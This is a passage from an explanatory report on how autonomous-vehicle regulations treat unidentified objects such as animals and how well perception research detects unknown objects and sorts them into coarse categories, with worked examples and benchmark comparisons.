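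UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The standard does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, and it requires them to monitor indicators that could show that a claim in the argument is false. For example, a company that claims its vehicles slow down for unidentified animate objects could count how often they fail to.

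IEEE 2846 (2022) covers assumptions about how other road users move. A planner that allowed for everything they could physically do would hardly ever move, so developers have to assume reasonable limits. For a set of common situations, the standard specifies which limits a safety model should include, such as a maximum speed, acceleration or reaction time. The assumptions depend on the type of road user, and developers choose the values.

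When an object's specific type is unknown, its coarse category would have to supply the limits. To be safe, developers would have to use the limits for the category's fastest and most agile members. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, while a dog running at 10 metres per second covers 20. If the software can classify something only as animate, it has to allow for the dog's speed. A broader category is easier to assign correctly but requires more cautious driving.

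### The new UN rules

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The two regulations have harmonised technical requirements but different legal effects, and neither was binding on manufacturers by early December.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that twelve parties established it by consensus on 24 June, with three abstentions. Each government now decides whether and how to bring it into national law.

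UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group expects to propose at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

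According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, an automated driving system must not cause a collision, must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers must justify their systems in a safety case, then monitor them in service and report safety-relevant occurrences. They can therefore use coarse categories if they can justify that choice.

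These requirements depend heavily on which objects count as relevant. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a nonprofit concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the question in July. The objection is fair, since "animal" covers insects as well as large mammals. A threshold for size or likely harm could address it without requiring the software to identify the species.

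Further proposals concerned the guidance that will accompany the two texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the working group expected to refine by September. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal to add animals and children to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle, as KitKat was. The stated reason is that neither can be expected to respond predictably to vehicle signals or traffic rules. This groups them by behavior, which helps a planner that cannot tell a crouching child from a large dog. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a proposal to add animals to the examples of driving situations and test scenarios.

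### What EU law requires

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is already in force and is more specific. It sets the conditions under which authorities can approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. Manufacturers must show that it is free of unreasonable risk, including risk from missed and false detections. They must also create scenarios beyond the listed ones to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. Two tables in the regulation illustrate how they might work out what could happen and how the vehicle should respond:

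| Object | Examples of events | Examples of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Crosses the road, walks beside it | Yield, slow down, stop |
| Cyclist | Rides in a lane, crosses the road | Yield, follow, move over within the lane, slow down, stop |
| Animal | Stands in the lane, moves into or out of it | None |
| Debris | Lies in the lane | None |
| Other dynamic object, such as a shopping cart | Stands in the lane, moves into or out of it | None |

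These are only examples, so the gaps do not exempt manufacturers from designing vehicles to respond to animals or debris. The regulation separately requires an ADS to detect an obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a lost load, and to brake or steer to avoid a foreseeable collision. But it gives the least guidance on the objects that perception systems are most likely to fail to classify.

The track tests effectively use coarse categories, because they divide objects by what would happen if the vehicle drove over them. The vehicle must avoid "unpassable" objects such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a fallen traffic sign. One of Avride's vehicles drove into an object of this kind in Dallas. For "passable" objects such as a small branch, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s². A manufacturer could pass the tests by training the software on dustbins and fallen signs, unless the authority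 chose objects unfamiliar to the software.

The numerical requirements for avoiding people depend on their category. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h, or an unobstructed cyclist who is crossing at up to 15 km/h. The skateboarder crossing at 12 km/h would be within the limit if classified as a cyclist but above it if classified as a pedestrian. If she is above the limit and the vehicle can no longer avoid her, it may switch to reducing the severity of the collision, provided the manufacturer can show that this improves safety.

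In March 2026 the European Commission added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sorts objects only by movement. A "permanent" object cannot move, a "static" object can move but does not during the relevant period, and a "dynamic" object is moving. A pillar is therefore permanent and a sleeping dog is static, but Autoware's speed threshold does not distinguish between them.

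The parking system must avoid colliding with any road user or obstacle in its path. But it bases its safe distance on the "smallest relevant object", which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and testers place it around the car and in its path. A cat may be smaller than this object, so a system could pass these tests without being able to detect a cat.

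The 2022 regulation also requires vehicles to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. The record must include the time, the place, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not have to include the label the software gave the object, so investigators in Europe could lack this information, as those who read American crash reports do.

### The German rule for unavoidable harm

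German law specifies what an automated vehicle should prioritize when it cannot avoid all harm. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry concluded that systems must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It also prohibited distinctions between people based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires an automated vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426 has a similar ban and also forbids prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over those outside.

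This legal rule uses coarse categories. The software needs to determine whether something is human, but not a person's age or an animal's species. The category "animate" is too broad for this because it includes both children and dogs. "Vulnerable road user" is specific enough, if the software can assign it reliably.

The German statute does not specify how certain the software must be. Suppose a vehicle cannot stop in time and must either hit an unidentified object or swerve into an empty parked car. If human life has absolute priority, even a 1% chance that the object is a person could justify swerving. The answer is less clear if swerving might injure a passenger. One approach would be to compare expected harm and swerve only if

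p × h > q × k,

where p is the probability that the object is a person, h is the harm to that person in a collision, q is the probability that swerving injures someone else, and k is the harm to them. The statute contains neither this formula nor a minimum value for p.

The ban on weighing personal characteristics also needs interpretation, because the EU regulation requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. A wheelchair user is a vulnerable road user, but may also have the kind of physical condition that the German commission ruled out as a basis for distinctions. The two requirements are compatible if "vulnerability" refers to how exposed someone is in traffic. Giving a child extra room in case they run into the road is probably compatible with the ban too, since the aim is to prevent a collision, not to choose a victim.

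The German ranking applies only once some harm is unavoidable. In Tempe, Uber's vehicle could have prevented the crash by slowing down earlier, without choosing between a person and anything else. The EU regulation covers that earlier stage with a more general duty to adapt to safety risks and give the highest priority to human life. This duty supports slowing down for an object that might be a person, but it does not explicitly require the software to presume that every unidentified object is a person.

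## Can perception systems detect objects they were never trained on?

Open-set detection means finding objects of known classes and marking any other objects as unknown. Current systems can do this for many large, clearly visible objects but miss many small ones. Making these systems sensitive enough to catch nearly all unfamiliar objects sharply increases false alarms.

### How the main methods work

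The methods that need the least computation reuse the scores of an ordinary classifier. For each object, a classifier calculates a raw score for every class it knows and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probability of 0.97 for "car" suggests a familiar object, while 0.40 for "car", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.25 for "bus" suggests that the object may be something else. A method can measure unfamiliarity from the highest probability, how evenly the probabilities are spread (their entropy), or the raw scores. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveOSS* that calculating such measures added at most 0.25 milliseconds per lidar frame.

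These methods fail when the classifier is confident about an unknown object. They also have trouble telling unknown objects from empty background, because the two can both get low confidence scores. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, compared a detector's confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background regions in everyday photographs. They measured the gap between two groups as the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. The gap was 0.53 between known objects and background, but only 0.13 between unknown objects and background.

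Another approach is to estimate "objectness", the likelihood that a box encloses a complete object of any kind. Zhang and colleagues suspected that ordinary detectors already hold useful information about this, so they examined the activations z in a detector's last hidden layer. They divided the total activation by the number of active units:

NAN(z) = (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d|) / (number of units with zᵢ > 0).

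Activations of 4, 0, 0 and 2 give 6/2 = 3, while four activations of 1.5 give 6/4 = 1.5, so the same total scores higher when it is concentrated. This measure separated unknown objects from background somewhat better than the detector's confidence did, with a gap of 0.20, but it also gave high scores to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edge of the image. To correct for this, a small model combined the measure with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. The model was trained on about 400 photographs with labels for both known and unknown objects, and it raised the gap to 0.54.

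On a test set of 890 photographs, the combined method had a recall of 39.2% for unknown objects. Recall is the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged here over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box must fit. The best competing method reached 37.6% but needed 140 hours of training on a powerful processor, while the small model trained in about a minute. When Zhang and colleagues removed the hidden-layer measure, recall fell only to 37.4%, so most of the performance came from the other inputs. The method had a clearer advantage in avoiding wrong labels. It gave 308 unknown objects a known label, compared with 881 for the next best method.

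Anomaly segmentation scores each image pixel or lidar point instead of drawing boxes around objects. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) describes a network that learns a typical pattern of internal features for each known class. A point gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from all of these patterns and its class probabilities are evenly spread. A separate part of the network learns to produce strong features for known classes, so weak features also raise the score. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes NDP, a method that also trains on artificial unknowns, made by distorting the shapes in lidar data with random noise.

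Grouping lidar points by proximity, as Autoware does, doesn't require object classes. But it may merge a person leaning on a parked car with the car, and a small object may return too few points to form a group. If a lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart vertically, they are about 31 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so at most one would hit a box 20 centimetres high.

Developers can combine these approaches. NDP flags unfamiliar points, then groups them into objects. In *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues used lidar and camera data together.

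### UNCOVER as a worked case

Schmarje and colleagues designed UNCOVER to find unknown objects fast enough for a moving vehicle. They added a class for unknown objects to a standard real-time detector, which draws boxes around objects and sorts them into eight traffic classes. To train the detector on the new class, they combined four pictures into each training image, two from driving data and two from collections of everyday photographs. They labeled objects in the everyday photographs as "unknown" if they did not belong to a traffic class.

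The detector could simply have memorised the kinds of object in those photographs. To discourage this, the researchers also trained it to predict an occupancy score, the share of a predicted box B that is covered by the true boxes G₁ to Gₙ of any objects:

occupancy = area of B ∩ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ) / area of B.

Suppose a predicted box of 10,000 pixels straddles two parked cars, whose true boxes are the same size and do not overlap. The predicted box covers 4,000 pixels of one car's box and 3,000 of the other's, so its occupancy is 7,000/10,000 = 0.7. The usual measure of fit, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the predicted box shares with one true box by the area the two boxes cover together, which gives at most 4,000/16,000 = 0.25. The IoU is low because the box fits neither car, even though most of the box contains car. This distinction is useful for unknown objects because detectors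 often locate them poorly.

At inference, UNCOVER keeps every box with a normal detection score of at least 0.01. It also keeps lower-scoring boxes if their predicted occupancy is at least 0.01, and marks these lower-scoring boxes as unknown.

An optional filter then uses a depth map, which gives the distance to each pixel, to remove shadows and road markings. The distance to a flat road changes steadily from the bottom of a box to the top, whereas the distance to an upright object is roughly constant. The filter keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth. Distant boxes always pass because the change is too small to measure. The filter could also remove a real hazard that lies flat, such as the fallen sign that an Avride vehicle drove into.

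Schmarje and colleagues tested the detector on Lost and Found, a set of street images with small obstacles such as lost cargo. Using occupancy instead of the detector's own objectness score raised recall from 48.6% to 58.6%. The published percentages fit a total of 181 objects, of which the detector would have found 106 instead of 88. In another dataset, the researchers treated traffic signs and traffic lights as unknown, and recall on them hardly changed, at about 39%. The everyday photographs come from collections that label traffic lights and street signs, so these objects may not have been entirely new to the detector.

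These tests measure recall using up to 100 boxes marked as unknown per image. A vehicle could not brake for that many candidates, so the figures are an upper limit on what a planner could use. The depth filter reduced UNCOVER's false positives on the road by about a quarter in two datasets without changing recall. Across several detectors, the filter's reported average recall gain is 4.1%, but more than half of that comes from one of the twelve comparisons.

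Slower methods found more objects. A segmentation network called RPL found 70% of the Lost and Found objects, compared with 50% for a version of UNCOVER trained on the same extra photographs. But RPL processed about 3 images a second, while UNCOVER processed about 26. At 45 mph, a car travels about 6 metres between RPL's images and less than 1 metre between UNCOVER's. Grounding DINO, which searches an image for objects on a written list, found 74% but was also too slow for real-time use.

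### What the scores measure

Pixel scores and object scores can differ greatly for the same detector. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, of which 96 show a mattress and 4 show a distant cat, both unknown. A detector flags the whole mattress, none of the cat and 999 of the other 99,900 pixels.

- Pixel recall is 96/100 = 96%.
- The false positive rate is 999/99,900 = 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are unknown, is 96/1,095 = 8.8%.
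- Object recall is 1/2 = 50%, because the detector missed the cat.

Benchmarks often report the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95), which is the share of ordinary pixels a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unknown pixels. In this example the rate is about 1%, which looks excellent even though the detector misses the cat. Large and nearby objects dominate the score because they cover the most pixels.

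Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all thresholds. Suppose there are four unknown objects, and a detector's candidates, ranked by score, match them in first, third and sixth place. It never finds the fourth object. Precision is 1/1 at the first match, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so

AP = (1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 ≈ 54%.

Recall is 75%, but AP is lower because false alarms were ranked above some real objects.

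On STU, a 2025 set of lidar scans with unexpected objects on the road, a method's score for individual points can differ widely from its score for whole objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that its method, NDP, had an FPR@95 of 3.3% and an AP of 61.3% for individual points on the hidden test set, where Mosco and colleagues reached an AP of 15.0%. But NDP correctly picked out only 25.6% of the unknown objects. MaxLogit, a much simpler method that uses the highest raw class score, picked out 26.1% despite an AP of less than 1%.

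NDP therefore raised fewer false alarms than MaxLogit but did not find more objects. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects NDP reported were real, compared with about 1% for MaxLogit. That is a large practical gain, since a vehicle could not use a detector that was wrong 99 times out of 100. Some of the misses may have been partial detections, because under the usual rule a predicted object counts only if it overlaps the true one by more than half. A planner might still avoid an object whose outline was only partly right.

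NDP's performance depended heavily on its training examples of unknown objects. When these were only leftover objects in the driving data, mostly a few repeated kinds such as bins, parking meters and lamps, AP on the validation set was 2%. With artificial shapes instead, AP was 67%. A developer who trains on a few odd objects labeled "unknown" may therefore get a detector for those objects and little else.

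### How the benchmarks compare

The benchmarks use different definitions of "unknown" and different scoring methods, so their percentages are rarely comparable.

| Benchmark | What counts as unknown | Sensor | Size | Main measure | A strong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, as used in Fishyscapes | Small obstacles on the road | Camera | About 181 objects in UNCOVER's test | Pixel AP and FPR@95; UNCOVER's test used box recall | 74% box recall, Grounding DINO (2024) |
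| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Objects placed on the road | Camera | 412 test images | Pixel AP and FPR@95 | 84% box recall on about 45 objects, RPL (2024) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Unusual objects anywhere in the scene | Camera | 100 test images | Pixel AP and FPR@95 | 100% box recall on about 16 objects, UNCOVER (2024) |
| CODA | Unusual objects in three existing driving datasets | Camera and lidar | 1,500 scans, 5,937 objects | Boxes | Zhang and colleagues show examples without a score |
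| STU (2025) | Unexpected obstacles, some placed by the researchers | Lidar and camera | 9,982 scans | Point AP and FPR@95, object recall | AP 61.3%, FPR@95 3.3%, object recall 25.6%, NDP (2026) |
| Three sets by Mosco and colleagues (2026) | Synthetic objects inserted into real scans | Lidar | 10,590 scans | Point AP and FPR@95 | Highest AP from 4% to 24%, depending on the set |
| DriveOSS (2026) | Objects outside 19 classes, on or right beside the road | Lidar and camera | 12,661 scans | Point AP and FPR@95, overlap with unknown objects | FPR@95 32.7% with AP 4.4%, Mosco and colleagues' method |

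The totals of 45 and 16 objects, like the 181 for Lost and Found, are inferred from the published percentages. With 16 objects, each one changes the score by more than six percentage points, so a perfect score on that set is weak evidence. The full test sets are larger, and *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses them to evaluate a method that needs no training on driving images, because it uses SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the road and supply the anomaly scores.

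Mosco and colleagues point out that CODA draws on existing datasets, so some of its unusual objects may also appear in a detector's training data. They avoid this in their own datasets by inserting computer models of objects into real scans. They place each model on a flat surface, keep only the points that the lidar's beams would hit and calculate how strongly the material would reflect the beams. This easily provides thousands of test objects, but Yan and colleagues argue that synthetic insertion cannot fully reproduce the reflections and noise from a real object.

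DriveOSS uses real objects and includes night, rain and snow, whereas STU has only clear daytime scenes. Yan and colleagues trained detectors on ordinary scenes and tested them on routes that did not overlap with the training routes. The detector with the highest average precision, 12.6%, had a false positive rate of 100% at 95% recall. It ranked some unknown points among the most likely to be unknown but others among the least likely, so it had to flag every point to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

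The method by Mosco and colleagues had the lowest FPR@95, but it was still 32.7%. An average DriveOSS test scan has about 300 points from unknown objects. If a scan has 100,000 points, a false positive rate of 32.7% means more than 32,000 false positives. With the threshold set on separate validation data to catch 95% of unknown points, the flagged area overlapped the real unknown objects by only 1.07%. Yan and colleagues did not test NDP, so it is unclear how much of the gap between STU and DriveOSS comes from harder scenes rather than weaker methods.

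Adding cameras did not reliably help in DriveOSS. For one detector, camera images improved the labelling of known classes by 13.5 percentage points in ordinary scenes but worsened it by 2.7 points in scenes with unknown objects. The images also lowered its AP for unknown objects under all five scoring methods. Developers cannot assume that a second sensor will make up for what the first one misses, at least when a single network learns to combine their data.

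### What counts as an object?

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that "detect the unknown" is not a well-defined task. A classifier decides whether an image belongs to a known class, but a detector must first decide which parts of a scene to report. Training labels settle this for known classes but not for unknown ones. Hosoya et al. ask, for example, whether a car's tyres are objects. A detector that reports them could be right or wrong depending on what the labellers had in mind.

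Experiments by Zhang and colleagues illustrate how much a detector's measured performance can depend on how thoroughly the test photographs are labelled. They took an existing test set, removed a few ambiguous photographs, such as one of a bowl of soup in which each vegetable might count as an object, and labelled the rest more thoroughly. The number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853. The same detector's recall fell from 48.1% to 39.2%, and the number of unknown objects it mistook for known ones rose from 104 to 308.

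Hosoya and colleagues also criticise two popular measures that count how often a detector gives an unknown object a known label, because a detector that ignored every unknown object would get a perfect score on both. They propose measuring average precision (AP) for unknown objects instead, which requires a definite list of target objects. They therefore limit the targets to unknown members of a stated super-class, a broad group such as "animal" that has some members in the training data. An unfamiliar species would then count as a target, but an unfamiliar chair would not.

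Researchers tested this by training detectors on a quarter of the animal classes in a large photo collection and treating the rest as unknown. A simple baseline, which called an object unknown when its two highest class scores were close together, had an average AP (average precision) of 41.8% for unknown animals, compared with 33.0% for OpenDet, a specialised method. The baseline also did better on unknown vehicles, with 18.7%. OpenDet did better on unknown traffic signs, but its score was only 9.9%. The researchers concluded that no method was good enough for practical use. Some training images may have contained unlabelled examples of the "unknown" animals, so the detectors may have already seen them.

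Because a road scene contains many super-classes at once, *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) extends the solution to cover several of them. Its benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 images with about 1.1 million labelled objects. A class counts as known if it is in the more common half of its super-class and has at least 60 examples. The rest count as unknown, which gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. The researchers removed object parts such as clothing, so their own rule settles the kind of question that Hosoya and colleagues raised about tyres.

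They also distinguish unknown objects that appear unlabelled in training images from those that never appear in them. A detector may learn to suppress the unlabelled objects. OpenImagesRoad keeps every image with an unknown object out of the training set.

Ammar and colleagues added two measures to the usual AP for unknown objects. One ignores labels and scores only location. The other accepts either "unknown" or a known class from the right super-class, so a helicopter labelled "airplane" counts as correct. On images containing only unknown objects, OpenDet and their own detector, OW-DETR++, had similar recall but very different strengths:

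| Measure | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of unknown objects | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| AP for objects marked "unknown" | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| AP for location only | 32.5% | 56.4% |
| AP with labels from the right super-class accepted | 11.7% | 37.9% |

OpenDet was better at recognising that an object was unknown, while OW-DETR++ was better at locating objects and more often labelled them as a related known class. OpenDet's average precision for unknown objects fell from 45.4% to 9.3% on the full test set, which also contains known objects. The full set is closer to a real street, where a detector can mistake known objects for unknown ones.

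The drawback of this clear definition is that anything outside the stated super-classes counts as a false detection. The benchmark also excludes every image with furniture or other indoor items, to limit it to road scenes. As a result, it cannot test whether a detector would notice an armchair that had fallen off a lorry.

A more useful criterion for a vehicle is whether it could hit the object. A tyre lying in the lane needs separate detection, unlike one on a parked car. Bunel, Gueriau and colleagues narrow the task to road objects for similar reasons in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*. In DriveOSS, an object outside the known classes counts as unknown if it is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it, while a bench further away is excluded from the score. A rule based on current position works well for boxes and ladders but less well for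 animals, because a horse in a field beside the road could be in the lane a few seconds later.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks score whether a detector found an object, but few score whether it identified the kind of object. STU labels each lidar point as ordinary, anomalous or unlabelled, so a detector gets the same credit for finding a bucket as for finding a dog. The super-class measure by Ammar and colleagues comes closer to testing coarse categories, but it also accepts "unknown" as an answer, so a detector can score well without ever identifying the super-class.

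The unknown objects in the road tests are also mostly inanimate. DriveOSS divides its objects into containers, furniture, tools, personal belongings, service equipment and debris, and none of the examples it lists is an animal. For STU, researchers placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards in the scenes. Good results on these sets would be weak evidence that a vehicle could detect an unfamiliar animal, especially a moving one. *OpenAD*, by Xia, Li and colleagues, covers a wider range of scenes by collecting unusual objects from five driving datasets, but its benchmark still tests detection rather than driving.

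DriveOSS scores each frame separately, so its recall doesn't measure how early a detector finds an obstacle. Suppose two detectors each find an obstacle in 20 of the 40 frames recorded as a car approaches it, one in the first 20 and the other in the last 20. Their recall is the same, but perhaps only the first finds the obstacle early enough for the car to stop. The first detector would also need a tracker that retains the obstacle after the detections end, which Uber's software failed to do properly in Tempe.

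None of these scores depends on what the vehicle does next. A detector that finds a plastic bag and a concrete block in the same lane gets credit for two correct detections, even if the planner brakes hard for the bag and drives into the block.

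## Can they place an unknown object in the right coarse category?

Software can often place an unknown object in the right coarse category if the object resembles familiar members of that category. It does much worse when the resemblance is weak. Few researchers have tested this on road scenes with object types excluded from training.

### Judging vulnerability without naming the object

Rühle, Rodner and Denzler (2015), in *Beyond Thinking in Common Categories*, skipped names altogether. They trained a classifier to predict how badly a collision would harm whatever lay ahead, on four levels:

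- Fatal: pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and babies in strollers.
- Heavy: oncoming vehicles.
- Medium: parked vehicles and vehicles driving ahead.
- Small: background objects such as walls, trees and poles.

They did not say where animals belong.

A stereo camera, which measures depth by comparing two views, supplied about 10,000 boxes around obstacles from 17 drives through city streets. For each box, the classifier compares small patches of the image and depth map with 25,000 sample patches and counts the closest matches. It ignores where each patch lies in the box, so it can handle a box that cuts off half a person or includes part of a neighbouring car.

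The classifier chose the right level for 83.6% of the boxes. Harmless background was much more common than people, so the researchers also averaged the success rates for the four levels, which gave 69.1%. A human expert who saw only the cropped images scored 91.7% and 83.6% on the same two measures. Random guessing would score 43.9% and 25.0%.

The researchers then merged the three lower levels and compared their classifier with a commercial pedestrian detector. The classifier was right 95.0% of the time and the detector 93.2%. But when accuracy was calculated separately for each of the two remaining levels and then averaged, the classifier scored only 66.8% and the detector 65.3%. Since people were rare in the data, these figures imply that the classifier recognised little more than a third of the obstacles at the fatal level.

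Each test held out one drive and trained on the other 16, so the software was tested on new streets but familiar kinds of object. Most of the pedestrians and poles in the test drive closely resembled ones in the training data. The study is good evidence that software can judge an object's vulnerability without naming it, but weak evidence that it can do so for an unknown object.

### How ProHOC chooses between a specific and a broad answer

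Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, held out some kinds of object from training. Their method uses a class hierarchy, a tree with specific classes as leaves and broader categories as the nodes above them. In their example, a vehicle trained on bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds meets a unicycle. The most useful answer would be "slow-moving vehicle", because much of the driving software treats that whole group alike.

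ProHOC adds an "unknown here" branch to every node above the leaves of its class hierarchy, for objects that belong to that node's category but to none of the known classes below it. If the vulnerable road user (VRU) node has the known classes "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a person on a unicycle belongs on its "unknown here" branch.

ProHOC trains a separate network for each depth of the tree. All the networks learn from the same pictures, but the upper ones get only the broad labels. An upper network therefore learns what pedestrians and cyclists have in common, while a lower one learns how they differ. When shown the unicyclist, the upper network should be confident about the broad category, while the lower one should be unsure which narrower label fits.

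The training data contain no unknown objects, so ProHOC has to estimate the "unknown here" probability from this uncertainty. For a category c, let p_y be the probability that the network one level down gives to each known class y within c, and let P be the sum of these probabilities. ProHOC adds two signs of doubt:

s = H + (1 − P).

The term 1 − P is the probability that the lower network gives to classes outside c. H is the entropy of the known classes within c after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one:

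H = −Σ q_y ln q_y, where q_y = p_y / P.

Entropy is high when several classes look equally likely. The share of c that goes to "unknown here" is then s / (s + P), and each known class gets p_y / (s + P).

Suppose the lower network gives the unicyclist 0.35 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.30 for everything outside VRU:

- P = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70.
- The rescaled probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, so H = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
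- s = 0.69 + 0.30 = 0.99.
- The "unknown VRU" share is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.70) ≈ 0.59. Pedestrian and cyclist get about 0.21 each.

If VRU itself has a probability of 0.9, the probability of "unknown VRU" is 0.9 × 0.59 ≈ 0.53.

The method would still miss an unknown object that the lower network confidently mistook for a known class. If the network gave 0.95 to pedestrian, 0.02 to cyclist and 0.03 to everything else, the "unknown VRU" share would be only 0.12. The entropy term also depends on how many known classes a category has. When the probability is split evenly among those classes and none falls outside the category, the unknown share is 0.41 for two classes and 0.70 for ten.

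ProHOC picks the node with the smallest expected distance from the truth, measured in steps along the tree, rather than the most probable node. In the example, leaving aside the 10% chance that the object is not a VRU, the expected distance is 0.41 steps for "VRU" and 1.0 for "pedestrian". This rule favours broad answers when the evidence is mixed. But it ignores harm, so mistaking a person for a bin counts the same as mistaking a bin for a person. A vehicle would need to weigh those errors differently when it chooses an action.

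### What ProHOC got right

Wallin and colleagues tested ProHOC on three collections of photographs, each with its own tree. They compared it with an ordinary classifier, which always names a known class, and with HSC, an earlier method for placing unknown images in a tree.

| Photographs | Known classes: ordinary classifier | Known classes: ProHOC | Unknown classes: HSC | Unknown classes: ProHOC |
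|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 14.4% | 22.7% |
| Biological species | 72.4% | 57.7% | 8.4% | 35.6% |
| General objects | 79.7% | 62.5% | 7.8% | 30.3% |

An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the right node. ProHOC placed about four times as many unknown images correctly as HSC on two of the collections and about one and a half times as many on the third, even though the researchers had tuned HSC's thresholds on the test images. Without the entropy term, ProHOC scored only 17–19% on unknown classes.

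The tradeoff was lower accuracy on known classes, because ProHOC sometimes gave a broad answer when a specific one would have been right. This may matter little to a planner. For example, calling a cyclist a "VRU" makes no difference if the vehicle would give an unidentified VRU the same room as a cyclist.

Requiring the exact node also makes the task harder than the one a vehicle faces. The trees had 28 to 77 nodes above the leaves, and ProHOC had to choose the right depth as well as the right branch. When the researchers supplied the correct depth, the networks chose the right category for 67–77% of the unknown images. This figure is probably more relevant because a planner with a few fixed categories sets the depth in advance, but it still means that 23–33% of the answers were wrong.

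The same experiment tested the shortcut of adding up an existing classifier's probabilities for narrow classes to get the probability of a broad one, such as adding pedestrian, cyclist and so on to get "VRU". On aircraft, this method was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for networks trained on the broad labels. On the other two collections, the gap was less than three percentage points.

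ProHOC can also classify an object as fitting nowhere in the tree. Its aircraft version did so for 78–94% of the pictures from three unrelated collections, with slightly lower accuracy on aircraft. A driving system would need this option for objects that belong to none of its categories.

The test images were not road scenes, and ProHOC classifies whole photographs, so another component would have to find the object first. A distant animal at dusk covers a few dozen pixels, far fewer than the animals in nature photographs.

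### When to trust a broad answer

The same three researchers built a successor, SemiHOC, which also learns from unlabelled pictures of both known and unknown classes. While developing it, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, found that ProHOC's confidence was a guide to its accuracy when it gave specific answers. They found no such link for "unknown here" answers, so a planner could not use the confidence to decide how far to trust them.

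They found a better number by adding up the probabilities of a node and everything below it. When this sum was high, the object nearly always belonged somewhere in that part of the tree. In the unicyclist example, "unknown VRU" has a probability of only 0.53, but the sum for VRU is 0.9. A planner that treats all VRUs alike needs only the sum. With coarse categories, the software can therefore have enough confidence in the category to act, even while it is uncertain whether the object is new.

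Of ProHOC's "unknown here" answers on biological species, 59% were either exactly right or too broad, and answers that are too broad are still true, though less informative. The rest were too specific or in the wrong branch.

SemiHOC uses the summed probability to label pictures for its own training. The researchers noticed that pictures of unknown species drifted towards overly specific labels as training went on, so they blocked labels that appeared unusually late. With 20 labelled pictures for each known species, SemiHOC's answers for unknown species were on average 0.69 steps from the truth, down from 0.81 without the unlabelled pictures. But the unknown species in the test also appeared, unlabelled, in the training data. The result therefore applies to kinds of object that a fleet has already recorded but nobody has named, and does not show how the software would treat a kind the fleet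 has never recorded.

### Finding and sorting in one step

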